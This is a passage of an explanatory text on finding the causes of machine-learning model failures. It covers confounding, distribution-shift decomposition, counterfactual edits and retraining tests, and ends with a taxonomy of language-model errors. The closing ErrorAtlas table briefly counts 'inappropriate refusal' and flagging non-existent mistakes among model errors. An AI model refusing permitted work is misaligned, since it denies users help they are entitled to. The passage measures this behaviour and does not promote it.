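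*FailureAtlas* looked for causes of errors in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. It requested 25 images of each of 758 things and counted a thing as a failure if fewer than 80% of its images passed an automatic check, which gave 162 failures. It then estimated how often each thing occurs in the training data, and attributed a failure to scarcity if the thing's frequency was below a chosen fraction of the average.

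Failed items were rarer on average than the full set, which supports a role for scarcity. But being rarer than average is weak evidence that scarcity caused an individual failure, because a few very common items can raise the average so far that most items fall below it, including many that the model draws well. A fairer check would compare error rates among items that are about equally rare. Scarcity also can't easily explain some failures, such as "badminton" and "sensor", which are relatively frequent. *FailureAtlas* suggests that poor data quality, the model's design or the difficulty of the subject may be responsible, and warns that adding data may not fully fix even the failures it attributes to scarcity.

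Many companies publish a model but not its training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) describes a way to use a model's internal representations to estimate how often a term occurred in that data. This could be useful, but it risks circular reasoning in error analysis. If a model represents a term badly for some other reason, the term may look rare, and the analyst will blame rarity for the errors.

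### Hard for any model or person

Snow may cover so much of a sign that nobody could recognise it. To find out, the analyst can run other models on the slice and ask people to label the same photographs. People should get the same input as the model, at the same resolution and without neighbouring video frames. The analyst should again compare the error rate on the slice with the rate on the rest of the data, since people make some mistakes everywhere.

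| Other models on the slice | People on the slice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than elsewhere | Worse than elsewhere | The input lacks information, or the task is hard |
| Worse than elsewhere | As good as elsewhere | The models share a gap in their training data or a limit of design |
| As good as elsewhere | As good as elsewhere | The problem lies in this model or its training |
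| As good as elsewhere | Worse than elsewhere | The task is hard for people, but this model could do better |

Testing other models on the same examples isn't enough to show whether those examples are inherently hard or just missing from the training data. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that examples that are difficult for larger language models are likely to be difficult for smaller ones too. The examples may be inherently hard, but many models also learn from similar data and so have similar gaps. A model trained on plenty of snowy scenes makes a better comparison. If it also misses the signs, adding more snow to the training data probably won't help. The analyst should correct the labels before comparing models.

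Asking the model how hard a case is doesn't work well either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, language models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. They could identify the hardest problems, but for the rest, their ratings had little relation to whether they succeeded. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on problems the models had given low difficulty ratings.

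### When another property does the damage

Suppose a model makes errors on 20.4% of photographs taken at night and 10.8% of those taken by day. A slice discovery method identifies "night photographs" as a problem group, and the gap of 9.6 percentage points appears again in fresh data. An analyst then sorts the photographs by sharpness.

| | Share blurred | Error rate if blurred | Error rate if sharp | Overall error rate |
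|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 60% | 30% | 6% | 20.4% |
| Day | 20% | 30% | 6% | 10.8% |

The overall rates follow from the other columns:

night: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 6% = 20.4%

day: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 6% = 10.8%

The model fails on 30% of blurred photographs and 6% of sharp ones, whether they were taken by day or at night. It does worse at night only because more of the night photographs are blurred.

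Comparing photographs of equal sharpness is a simple form of matching. Another approach is weighting. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare a model's performance across groups of people. The paper weights the whole dataset to have the same mix as the group, then compares the two error rates. If there are equally many day and night photographs, 75% of the blurred ones and a third of the sharp ones were taken at night. Giving each blurred photograph a weight of 3/4 and each sharp one a weight of 1/3 produces a dataset that is 60% blurred. Its error rate is 20.4%, the same as at night, so the difference in blur accounts for all of the higher error rate at night.

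If night also affected errors, the error rates of night photographs and other photographs would still differ at the same level of blur. Suppose night adds five points to both error rates, making them 35% for blurred photographs and 11% for sharp ones. The overall error rate at night is 25.4%, and the overall gap is 14.6 points. The difference in blur accounts for 9.6 of these points, and the other 5 remain after matching photographs by blur.

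An association in the combined data can even reverse within every subgroup, which is called Simpson's paradox. If the model errs on 27% of blurred night photographs and 4% of sharp night photographs, it does better at night than by day at each blur level. Yet its overall error rate is still higher at night (17.8%) than by day (10.8%). *De-paradox Tree* (2026) describes an algorithm that searches for such reversals.

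Matching does not show how blur and darkness are related. Perhaps people who photograph at night own worse cameras, in which case the cameras cause the blur and darkness has no effect. Or darkness may require long exposures, which blur the picture. Darkness would then cause errors through blur, and better lighting would reduce them. The table would look the same in both cases, but it does show that training on more sharp night photographs would be a poor use of money.

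*Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) analyses a setting in which recorded features influence both group membership and the outcome. In this setting, if those features no longer differ between the groups within a subgroup, any difference in outcome that remains there is causal. For the photographs, this means that blurred night photographs must match blurred day photographs in everything else that affects errors, such as rain. Researchers can check this only for recorded factors.

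Earlier research had found that models reading chest X-rays detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used slice discovery to look for the reason. The groups with the best and worst results differed in how common chest drains were. In both sexes, the model was more confident that a lung had collapsed when the patient had a drain, whether or not it actually had. In one of the two datasets, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women.

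On that dataset's original test data, performance differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001). When Olesen and colleagues made drains equally common in the test data for both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains explain much of the gap, but a smaller difference may remain. The groups also differed in their other illnesses, and the researchers did not test whether this contributed to the gap.

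Small samples are a general problem for matching. A hundred night photographs include only about 40 sharp ones, and those contain two or three errors, so an analyst could easily miss a real effect of darkness. Matching on rain and camera type as well would leave even fewer photographs in each group.

Earlier researchers had labelled the drains, but *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) suggests that the attributes people record often miss the main factors that affect a model's performance. Olesen and colleagues found such a factor when studying atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. They noticed heart monitor cables in the images and labelled a sample of 100 images from each group. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the sample from the worst-performing group and 10% of the sample from the best. Among patients with the condition,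 the figures were 50% and 99%. The model had apparently learned to treat cables as a sign of disease, which matching on the recorded data would not have revealed.

An analyst who finds the property that causes the errors still has to find out why it causes them. A model may fail on blurred photographs because blur destroys detail or because the training data contained few of them. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their adjusted comparison can't distinguish a poor fit, caused for example by underrepresentation, from differences that would remain even with the best possible model. The analyst therefore still has to count the blurred photographs in the training data and find out how well people and other models do on blurred photographs.

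### Splitting a fall in performance

Similar arithmetic applies when a model does worse in a new hospital or a later year. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from a standard formula with two parts. Let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of inputs of kind x in the old and new data, and let e_old(x) and e_new(x) be the model's error rates on them. Then

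change in error rate = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] × e_old(x) + Σ q(x) × [e_new(x) − e_old(x)]

The first sum measures the change in the mix of inputs, often called covariate shift. The second measures the change in the link between input and right answer, called outcome shift or concept shift. If x describes the whole input, a fixed model gives the same output for the same x, so its error rate on x can change only if the right answers do. If x records only blur, the second sum also includes the effects of any other changes in the photographs.

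In the original example, with day as the old data and night as the new, the mix accounts for 9.6 points and the link for none. The split is less clear when the mix and the link interact. Suppose darkness raises the error rate on blurred photographs to 40% but leaves it at 6% on sharp ones. The night error rate is then 26.4%, and analysts can divide the 15.6-point gap between the mix and the link in several ways.

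| Method | Mix | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first, then the link | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Change the link first, then the mix | 13.6 | 2.0 |
| Average the two orders (the Shapley value) | 11.6 | 4.0 |
| Compare the link on a shared mix | 12.0 | 3.6 |

All four are correct arithmetic, so an analyst who reports that "the mix explains 12 points" should also state the method. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use the Shapley value. The shared mix comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, who give most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets:

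s(x) is proportional to p(x) × q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

For the photographs, the shared mix is 36% blurred. Moving from the old mix to the shared one, at the old error rates, adds 3.8 points, which Cai and colleagues interpret as familiar but harder inputs becoming more common. The changed link adds 3.6 points on the shared mix. Moving from the shared mix to the new one, at the new error rates, adds the remaining 8.2 points, which they interpret as poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in the old data. For data with many features, they train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and use its probabilities to compute the weights.

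Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. The model was trained in West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, but it was only 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 percentage points of the drop to a changed link between the inputs and employment, 0.8 to familiar but harder cases and 1.4 to rare or unseen ones. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left out education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so people who look the same in the remaining data have different chances of having a job in the two states. The method therefore detected the effect of the missing factor as a changed link, but could not identify the factor as education. A new model trained on West Virginia data that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland. This fits the diagnosis, although education may also improve predictions in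 both states.

The method is less reliable at separating rare inputs from absent ones. When Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population, the method attributed 17.2 points of the drop in performance to rare or unseen inputs. When young people were merely overrepresented in training, it attributed 5.2 points to rare or unseen inputs and 2.0 to familiar but harder cases. Reweighting the existing data in this second case raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without collecting more. But "rare or unseen" was still the largest part, and someone who relied on it could have paid for an unnecessary survey. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between these two categories can be arbitrary. Counting the older people in the training data would have been a more direct check.

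The result also depends on how one describes the inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two models that classify land use in satellite images, each of which lost about 7 points on newer images. For a standard model, a change in the mix of images accounted for the entire fall. For a model trained to represent old and new images alike, 5.3 points came from a changed link between the model's internal representation of an image and the correct answer. The images were the same in both cases, but Cai and colleagues described them using each model's own representation. A changed link therefore need not reflect any change in the world.

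These formulas describe differences between datasets without any causal assumptions, as long as the datasets overlap. If every night photograph were blurred and every day photograph sharp, no calculation could separate darkness from blur. Treating the parts as causes also requires that the recorded features include every important common cause and that the analyst know which variables influence which.

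Zhang and colleagues show why the direction matters. Suppose a model predicts Y as φ times X, and the average of both variables rises from μ₁ to μ₂. This could happen because Y influences X, as when patients become sicker and a blood marker rises. It could also happen because X influences Y, as when doctors give higher doses and patients respond more strongly. In their example, the average squared error changes by the same amount either way:

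(1 − φ)² × (μ₂² − μ₁²)

In the first case the change began with the illness, which is what the model has to predict. In the second it began with the dose, which is the model's input. The analyst generally can't tell which is right from data alone, so the method requires them to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. It also assumes that every variable in the graph has been observed. *ShapShift* (2026) notes that earlier methods either rely on assumptions about causes, the structure of the change or domain knowledge, or give only a coarse split.

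A group can also have a higher error rate without any fault in the model. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will usually perform unequally when groups differ in their features or in how often the outcome occurs. In US census data, differences in recorded features explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups for predicting income than for predicting public health insurance. For insurance, including a person's group as an input also improved predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that the link between the recorded features and public insurance coverage differs between groups, but it doesn't explain why.

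More recent methods look for the variables behind a change. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) searches for the features that drive a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, first tests whether performance has fallen unacceptably in any sufficiently large subgroup. If so, it tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain the fall, without requiring a full causal graph.

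Choosing a subgroup can create misleading associations, known as collider bias. For example, if a subgroup contains only photographs that are dark or blurred, all the bright ones must be blurred, and brightness will seem to cause errors. To reduce this risk, SHIFT discards features unrelated to error before it tests for a change in the mix. It then keeps every explanation it cannot reject from the data. With little data it may reject hardly any, so a long list of possible causes may only mean that the sample was small. Singh and colleagues rely on a human expert to verify which of the listed variables are true causes.

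## Testing a proposed cause by changing it

Comparing existing cases can leave an analyst with several possible causes, and the analyst then has to run a counterfactual test to choose among them. Wu and colleagues made such tests one of three principles for error analysis and built all three into Errudite, a program for studying the mistakes of models that work with text.

1. State the suspected cause precisely enough for a program to find every case that fits it. "Longer than 20 words" will do, but "long" won't.
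2. Count it across the whole dataset, including cases the model got right.
3. Test it by changing those cases and running the model again.

### A wrong name of the right type

Errudite's main example concerns BiDAF, an older model that answers a question by selecting a few words from a Wikipedia paragraph. When asked who created the 2005 theme for Doctor Who, BiDAF chose John Debney, who arranged the theme in 1996, instead of Murray Gold. One hypothesis is that BiDAF correctly identifies that the question calls for a person but selects the wrong one, a "distractor". Another is that BiDAF can't combine information from several sentences.

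Wu and colleagues wrote a query to find errors that fit the distractor hypothesis. It selected cases where the right answer was a name, date, number or similar item, the paragraph contained others of the same type, and BiDAF gave an answer of that type that shared no words with the right one. The query returned 192 errors, or 5.7% of the total. On its own, this result shows only that these errors fit the hypothesis, which is the sharing claim.

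They then counted right answers as well, adding one condition at a time.

| Questions | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| All | 68% |
| The answer is a name, date, number or similar item | 80% |
| The paragraph also contains others of that type | 79% |
| BiDAF's answer is also of the right type | 88% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that BiDAF handles distractors fairly well, but the table supports this less firmly than it seems to. The 80% group includes the 79% group, so comparing the two can hide a real difference. If nine in ten paragraphs in the 80% group contained a distractor, accuracy on the rest would be 89%, since 0.9 × 79 + 0.1 × 89 = 80. The 88% is higher partly by construction, because the last condition keeps only answers of the right type, which removes some wrong answers but no right ones. The 88% does show that BiDAF usually picks the right item once it has the right type.

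To test the cause itself, Wu and colleagues replaced the name that BiDAF had wrongly chosen in each of the 192 paragraphs with "#" and ran the model again.

| BiDAF's new answer | Errors | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 91 (48% in the paper's rounding) | The name's presence was a cause of these errors |
| Wrong in a different way | 56 (29%) | Removing this one name was not enough |
| The same place in the text, now containing "#" | 45 (23%) | BiDAF did not need the name to make this error |

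Almost all of the 56 new wrong answers were other distractors, which fits the hypothesis. For the other 45 errors, the words around the name may have led BiDAF to its answer, for instance because they resembled the question.

Even the 91 corrected errors don't show that the type of the name mattered. The edit deletes whatever BiDAF chose, forcing it to choose again, which could correct many kinds of error. A control would delete the chosen words in errors where BiDAF picked words of the wrong type. If about half of those errors were also corrected, sharing a type with the answer would not explain the corrections. A more precise test would replace "John Debney" with either another person's name or a date. If the hypothesis is right, BiDAF should choose the new name more often than the date.

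The result also covers only a small share of BiDAF's errors. If 192 errors are 5.7% of the total, BiDAF made about 3,370, and the 91 corrected ones are 2.7% of them. Distraction seems to be a real cause of some errors, but eliminating it in this group would still leave more than 95% of all the errors.

### What to change, and what to compare it with

Some people who tried Errudite worried that edits might have side effects. An analyst can measure these with a control edit, which resembles the real edit but leaves the suspected cause unchanged. If the control edit also changes the model's answers, part of the result comes from the editing itself.

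| What changes | Procedure | Control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Rewrite each case without the suspected property | Rewrite it again to put the property back |
| Images | Alter one object, or redraw the image with one setting changed | Run the image through the same editor and ask for no change |
| Internal state | Overwrite an activation or a concept while the model runs | Make an equally well-chosen edit somewhere else |
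| Training data | Add or remove examples with the property, then retrain | Add or remove the same number of random examples, then retrain |

### Rewriting text twice

Language models can rewrite thousands of texts cheaply, but they change more than they should. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score language models' responses and help train them. When the researchers told GPT-4o to change only one property of a text, it nearly always corrected typos as well.

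To see how much this matters, they took film reviews and added typing errors only to those that began with a vowel. An opening vowel should have almost no effect on a reward model's score. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o's version without the opening vowel scored −5.6, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the vowel cost the review two points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. It still scored −5.6. Their estimate uses only the two rewritten versions:

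effect = score(property removed, then restored) − score(property removed) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

Both versions have corrected spelling, so the correction cancels out. Across the whole set of reviews, the estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added. The estimate from comparing originals with single rewrites moved further from zero as the typos increased.

The method assumes that the unwanted changes are about the same in both directions and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the property. The first assumption could easily fail for a question such as "How many ducks are in the picture?" if the rewriter simplifies the wording when it removes the counting but doesn't complicate it again when it puts the counting back. The second is doubtful when the outcome is right or wrong instead of a score. If correcting the spelling alone makes nearly every answer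 right, the suspected property can cause few errors, and its effect will look smaller than it is on the original texts.

### Editing photographs and drawing charts

Image-editing programs cause similar problems. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), researchers gave the model Qwen3.5-9B a photograph and a sentence, and asked whether the photograph supported the sentence, contradicted it or did neither. They used an editing program to remove one object from each of 500 photographs. As a control, they ran the same photographs through the program with instructions to preserve the content.

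| How the model answered | Answers changed after removing an object | Answers changed after the control edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 9.4% | 3.6% | 5.8 points |
| Reasoning first | 13.8% | 8.0% | 5.8 points |

Without the control, an analyst would conclude that removing objects affects the model much more when it reasons first. With the control, the difference disappears, and more than half of the 13.8% could be due to the editing program. The control may still understate the effect of editing, because removing an object also requires the program to paint new background where the object stood. Removing an irrelevant object of similar size would be a better control. These figures also count changed answers, which aren't necessarily errors, since removing a dog can make "a dog is running" false.

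Someone also has to check that each edit worked as intended. Three annotators judged a sample of 60 edited pairs from the same project. In 93% of their judgments the right object was gone, and in 86% the question still made sense. Automatic filters had already removed about 60% of the attempted edits, so the results apply to photographs that are easy to edit. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a different filter that requires enough change inside the intended region and very little outside it. This filter catches misplaced edits but can miss edits that are in the right place and look artificial.

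Many image generators have a setting that controls how closely the picture follows an instruction. According to *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), raising it to strengthen an edit can also exaggerate attributes that should stay the same. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that replacing a word in the instruction with a synonym can noticeably change the result. An analyst should therefore try several wordings before attributing an effect to the property they describe.

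A model might also do worse on the edited pictures because they look artificial, if they come from an image generator and the ordinary ones come from a camera. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) deals with this by passing the ordinary pictures through the same generator without changing their labels, so that both sets share the generator's look.

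Charts allow much cleaner tests because a program can redraw one from its data with a single setting changed. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *LegendBench* that models use the order of entries in a chart's legend as a shortcut. Legends often list a chart's lines from highest to lowest, so a model can tell where a line ranks by reading only the legend. The researchers redrew each chart with its legend entries rotated, until every entry had appeared once in every position. The data, lines, colours, questions and right answers stayed the same.

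Qwen3.5-27B was right 58% of the time when a line's place in the legend matched its rank, but only 30% when the two conflicted. In 36% of the conflicting cases, its answer matched the line's position in the legend. Nothing else about the charts changed, so this is strong evidence that legend order affects the model's answers.

Other parts of *LegendBench* use legend reordering as a control edit, because a model that reads the chart properly should give the same answer afterwards. Whether an edit counts as a control therefore depends on the hypothesis. An analyst who assumes that legend order is harmless and uses it as a control for something else would subtract the effect of a real cause of error along with the side effects.

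### Overwriting the model's internal state

An analyst who suspects that a particular part of a model causes a fault can edit that part while the model runs. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how much a successful edit proves. They used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, which are small components that carry information between words. Earlier research had edited the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones, and the model's answers became more truthful.

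Wang and Veitch first repeated the edits at 16 heads chosen at random. These edits often had no noticeable effect, and the difference from the selected heads was highly significant (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the procedure calculated each edit from the same measurements used to select the original 16 heads, so it may have produced poor edits at other heads. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that truthfulness resides in the selected heads.

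They therefore used a training procedure to search for the best edit at each set of heads. With these edits, changing the random heads often worked as well as changing the selected ones, and about as well as adjusting the model much more broadly. They then tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them each produced the same improvement on its own, and none of the five had looked promising in the original measurements.

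A successful edit shows that someone can control the behaviour from the edited location, but not that the behaviour, or a fault in it, originates there. The experiment also shows that a control edit needs as much effort as the edit under test, because a weak control makes almost any hypothesis look good.

An earlier study, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), examined edits that make a language model state something false. On the main measure of success, the editing method averaged 99% at one layer of the model and above 96% at nearly every other layer. Because the edits worked at almost every layer, their success can't show where the model stored the original fact.

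An analyst working with the named concepts that Konforti and colleagues use can run a basic control by replacing a concept's value with the same value. If the model's answer changes, the editing code has a fault.

### Two causes that hide each other

Two faults in an input can hide each other, just as a wrong answer key can hide a model's miscount. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign is both dark and blurred, and either fault alone would make a vision system miss the sign.

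| | Dark | Well lit |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | Missed | Missed |
| Sharp | Missed | Recognised |

Neither brightening nor sharpening the photograph helps on its own, because the other flaw remains. An analyst who tries each change separately will wrongly conclude that neither darkness nor blur causes the error. This is the reverse of the agent example, where the run failed only if two steps both went wrong, so correcting either step was enough.

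The solution is to test for sufficiency as well. The analyst can start from a sharp, well-lit version that the system gets right, then add darkness and blur separately. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) applies this approach to the controllers of physical machines. Given a scenario in which obstacles lead to a failure, its method looks for the smallest sets of obstacles that reproduce the failure by themselves. Several sets may each be sufficient.

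The same thing probably happened in some of the 56 cases where BiDAF switched from one distractor to another. Replacing every distractor in the paragraph at once would show whether the error had persisted only because other distractors remained. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for ten suspected causes, so the analyst usually has to choose the few most likely.

### From single cases to the whole slice

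An edit that corrects some errors may still leave the performance gap unexplained. The vision system described earlier recognises 80% of stop signs overall but misses 180 of 400 in snow. Suppose an analyst digitally removes the snow from the images of the 180 missed signs, and the system then recognises 60 of them. This result does not by itself show that snow causes a third of these errors.

That conclusion is premature because the edits may also cause errors on photographs the system used to get right, and some of the 60 may have been near misses that almost any change would have corrected. The analyst therefore needs to edit all 400 photographs and separately make a control edit to each original, such as repainting an equally large area without removing any snow.

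| Version of the 400 photographs | Misses corrected | New misses | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 180 (45%) |
| Snow removed | 60 | 30 | 150 (37.5%) |
| Control edit | 40 | 30 | 170 (42.5%) |

Removing the snow lowers the miss rate by 5 points compared with the control. The performance gap was 25 points, so on this evidence snow explains about a fifth of it. The rest might come from dim light, distance or anything else the edit left unchanged.

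Because both versions come from the same photographs, the analyst should compare the two versions of each photograph. Suppose the system misses the sign only in the control version for 50 photographs, and only in the snow-free version for 30 others. If removing snow made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that removing snow has an effect, but a weak basis for estimating the size of that effect.

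The result also depends on which cases the analyst edits. Reber and colleagues found that the effect of removing a property from cases that have it can differ substantially from the effect of adding it to cases that don't. Removing snow from snowy photographs helps explain why the slice has a high error rate, while adding snow to clear photographs helps predict what might happen if the company launched the system somewhere colder. The effects could differ because the clear photographs may show larger or better-lit signs, which the system could recognise even under snow.

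The legend experiment shows how much a proven cause can leave unexplained. Suppose that each of the model's answers came from reading the chart, copying the legend position or guessing. Let r and s be the shares of answers that come from reading and copying, and g the share of answers that are guesses and happen to match a given rank. Then

- right answers when order and rank match: r + s + g = 0.58
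- right answers when they conflict: r + g = 0.30
- answers that follow the legend when they conflict: s + g = 0.36

Solving these gives r = 0.22, s = 0.28 and g = 0.08. On this simplified account, copying produces 28% of all answers. But the model is wrong on 70% of the conflicting charts, so copying would explain only 40% of those errors. A model that guessed instead of copying would still get most of them wrong.

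### When a repair works

A successful repair doesn't prove a diagnosis, though developers often treat it as proof. If a program reports that a model fails on snowy stop signs, a developer might add photographs of snowy stop signs to the training data and see accuracy rise. The diagnosis could still be wrong, because the same photographs would also help if the real problem were dim light, and extra training of any kind might help too.

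Bayes' rule shows how little such a success can mean. Suppose the developer initially gives the diagnosis a 50% chance of being right, and the repair would work 90% of the time if it is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. Then

P(right | repair worked) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The repair may have made the product much better, but it adds very little evidence for the diagnosis. If a test would succeed 90% of the time when the diagnosis is right and only 20% of the time when it is wrong, a success would raise the probability that the diagnosis is right from 50% to 82%.

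To test a proposed cause, a developer can train several copies of the model on equal amounts of different data, then measure each copy's performance on new photographs of snowy stop signs.

| Photographs added | If the model lacks practice with snow | If it lacks practice with dim light | If any extra training helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy and dim | Large gain | Large gain | Some gain |
| Snowy and bright | Large gain | Little gain | Some gain |
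| Dim, without snow | Little gain | Large gain | Some gain |
| Random | Little gain | Little gain | Some gain |

The top row is the repair most developers would try, and it can't tell snow from dim light. The two middle rows can.

In *LegendBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that the model Qwen3-8B was weak at matching legend entries to the marks in a chart and at reading values. They trained one copy on examples aimed mainly at those weaknesses and another on the same amount of randomly chosen *LegendBench* examples. Neither set of training examples came from ChartQA, a separate test.

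| Accuracy (%) | Before | Random examples | Targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All *LegendBench* questions | 58.0 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| Matching entries to marks (targeted) | 52.9 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| Reading values (targeted) | 43.6 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
| Reading the legend itself | 75.5 | 80.3 | 83.6 |
| Reasoning about the chart | 47.1 | 55.1 | 52.1 |
| ChartQA | 83.8 | 82.7 | 84.3 |

Targeted training raised overall accuracy by 9.7 points, but training on random examples raised it by 6.5. Without this comparison, the whole improvement would have seemed to support the diagnosis. Matching improved by 16 points with targeted examples and 9 with random ones, while reasoning improved more with random ones. This pattern suggests that the model did lack practice in matching. The evidence is weaker for reading values, where targeting added less than two points. The table gives a single figure for each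 setting, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance in training.

*EvalTree* compares diagnoses more strictly. Its developers generated equal numbers of training questions from the weaknesses *EvalTree* had found, from those that two rival methods had found, and from a general description of the benchmark. They repeated the training five times for each set. The models trained on questions from the weaknesses *EvalTree* had found scored highest on tests of mathematics and of programming for data science.

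This is good evidence that *EvalTree*'s list of weaknesses is more useful than the other two lists. But its descriptions also tend to be more specific, and specific descriptions may lead to better training questions. *EvalTree* can also list a model's strengths, so one way to test this would be to generate training questions from equally specific strengths. If those questions helped just as much, the improvement would have little to do with targeting weaknesses.

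Without such a comparison, even a careful result can be explained in more than one way. *ProbeLLM* reports that training on the failures it found improved performance on error-prone questions but left performance on general questions unchanged. The gains levelled off after 150 to 200 examples. The stable general score makes it unlikely that the models improved at everything, but it doesn't show which feature of the failures the training addressed.

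Removing training data tests a diagnosis more directly than adding data does. A developer could delete the harmful examples that InfEmbed lists, retrain the model, and compare the result with that of deleting the same number of random examples from the same classes.

*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes a language model that became less reliable after further training on answers generated by a program. Those answers contained the same kinds of error that the model made, so the training data are enough to explain its errors. The paper acknowledges that the training method might also have contributed, and proposes a test that it did not run. The test would use questions whose closest training examples are known to be correct, and compare the model's performance on them before and after training. If the model got worse only where the training answers were wrong, that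 would establish the data as the cause.

A failed repair is also inconclusive. Fifty new photographs may be too few, or a second cause may still be producing the errors. Before giving up a diagnosis, the developer should check whether the model has learned from the added photographs. If it recognises snowy signs in those but not in photographs it was not trained on, it has probably memorised them, and the experiment has not yet tested the diagnosis.

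### Do counterfactual examples help people find causes?

Software developers face a similar problem when a test fails and they don't know why. *Causal Testing* (Johnson, Brun and Meliou, 2020) presents Holmes, a tool that makes many small changes to a failing test's input and shows the developer the passing inputs most similar to the original. In one example, a program crashes on the number "0Xfade" but accepts "0xfade". The only difference is the capital X, which leads the developer to a line of code that fails to check for it.

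In a study of Holmes, 37 developers, most of them students, worked on six real defects from a widely used software library. Each worked on three with Holmes and three without, in random order, and explained in writing what had caused each test to fail.

| | With Holmes | Without Holmes |
|---|---|---|
| Named the cause correctly | 96 of 112 (86%) | 88 of 110 (80%) |
| Repaired the defect correctly | 80 of 83 (96%) | 80 of 86 (93%) |

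The paper reports that Holmes improves developers' ability to identify causes, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Its p-value of 0.17 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives roughly 0.3. The paper also wrongly describes this p-value as an 83% probability that the two groups differ. The figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 16. Of the six defects, developers using Holmes did better on four and worse on two, and they took longer on five.

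The participants liked Holmes. Of the 37, 20 rated the similar passing tests "very useful", and only 5 found the standard testing program more useful without Holmes. These ratings are a reason to develop the idea further, but they don't measure whether Holmes helps people find the right cause more often.

Holmes can also expose the defect with a single pair of inputs, because the library's code either checks for a capital X or doesn't. A machine-learning model with low confidence in an answer, however, may change it after almost any small edit, and the most similar input it gets right may differ from the original in something irrelevant. A similar tool for machine-learning models would therefore have to show many pairs with the same change, including those where the error remained.

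## Explaining failures of language models and agents from their transcripts

A language model usually writes out some reasoning before its answer. An AI agent leaves a trace, a full record of its messages, tool calls and results. A program can give this text to a second language model and ask what went wrong. The second model can point to a particular sentence or step, which a word pattern or a cluster of photographs can't do. But it only reads the text and doesn't test whether changing that step would prevent the failure, so its answer is a hypothesis about the cause.

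### Sorting thousands of wrong answers

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, describe a method, ErrorMap, that has three stages.

1. A language model diagnoses each wrong answer. It receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and writes a short label for the first major error.
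2. The language model builds categories. It reads the labels in batches, drafts categories and revises them as more labels arrive.
3. The language model assigns each error to one category. It can repeat the second and third stages within a category to find subcategories.

In one example, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had to solve a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive whole numbers. The solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in any of three orders. The model found all three but put only one in its final answer, and ErrorMap labelled the error "Incomplete solution set". ErrorMap's diagnosis also included a second fault, that the model stopped its search before trying 9 as the largest number. No solution has 9 as its largest number, so finishing the search would not have changed the answer, but listing all three orders would have corrected it. The label is therefore right here, but ErrorMap does not test whether fixing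 a fault would correct the answer.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures, roughly 7,000 in all, and obtained the 17 categories they call ErrorAtlas.

| Category | Share | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | Counting error | 4.7% |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% | Answer selection error | 4.4% |
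| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | Naming or symbol error | 3.2% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | Tool usage error | 2.8% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | Unit conversion error | 1.8% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | Inappropriate refusal | 1.4% |
| Irrelevant content | 7.1% | Flagging a mistake that isn't there | 1.0% |
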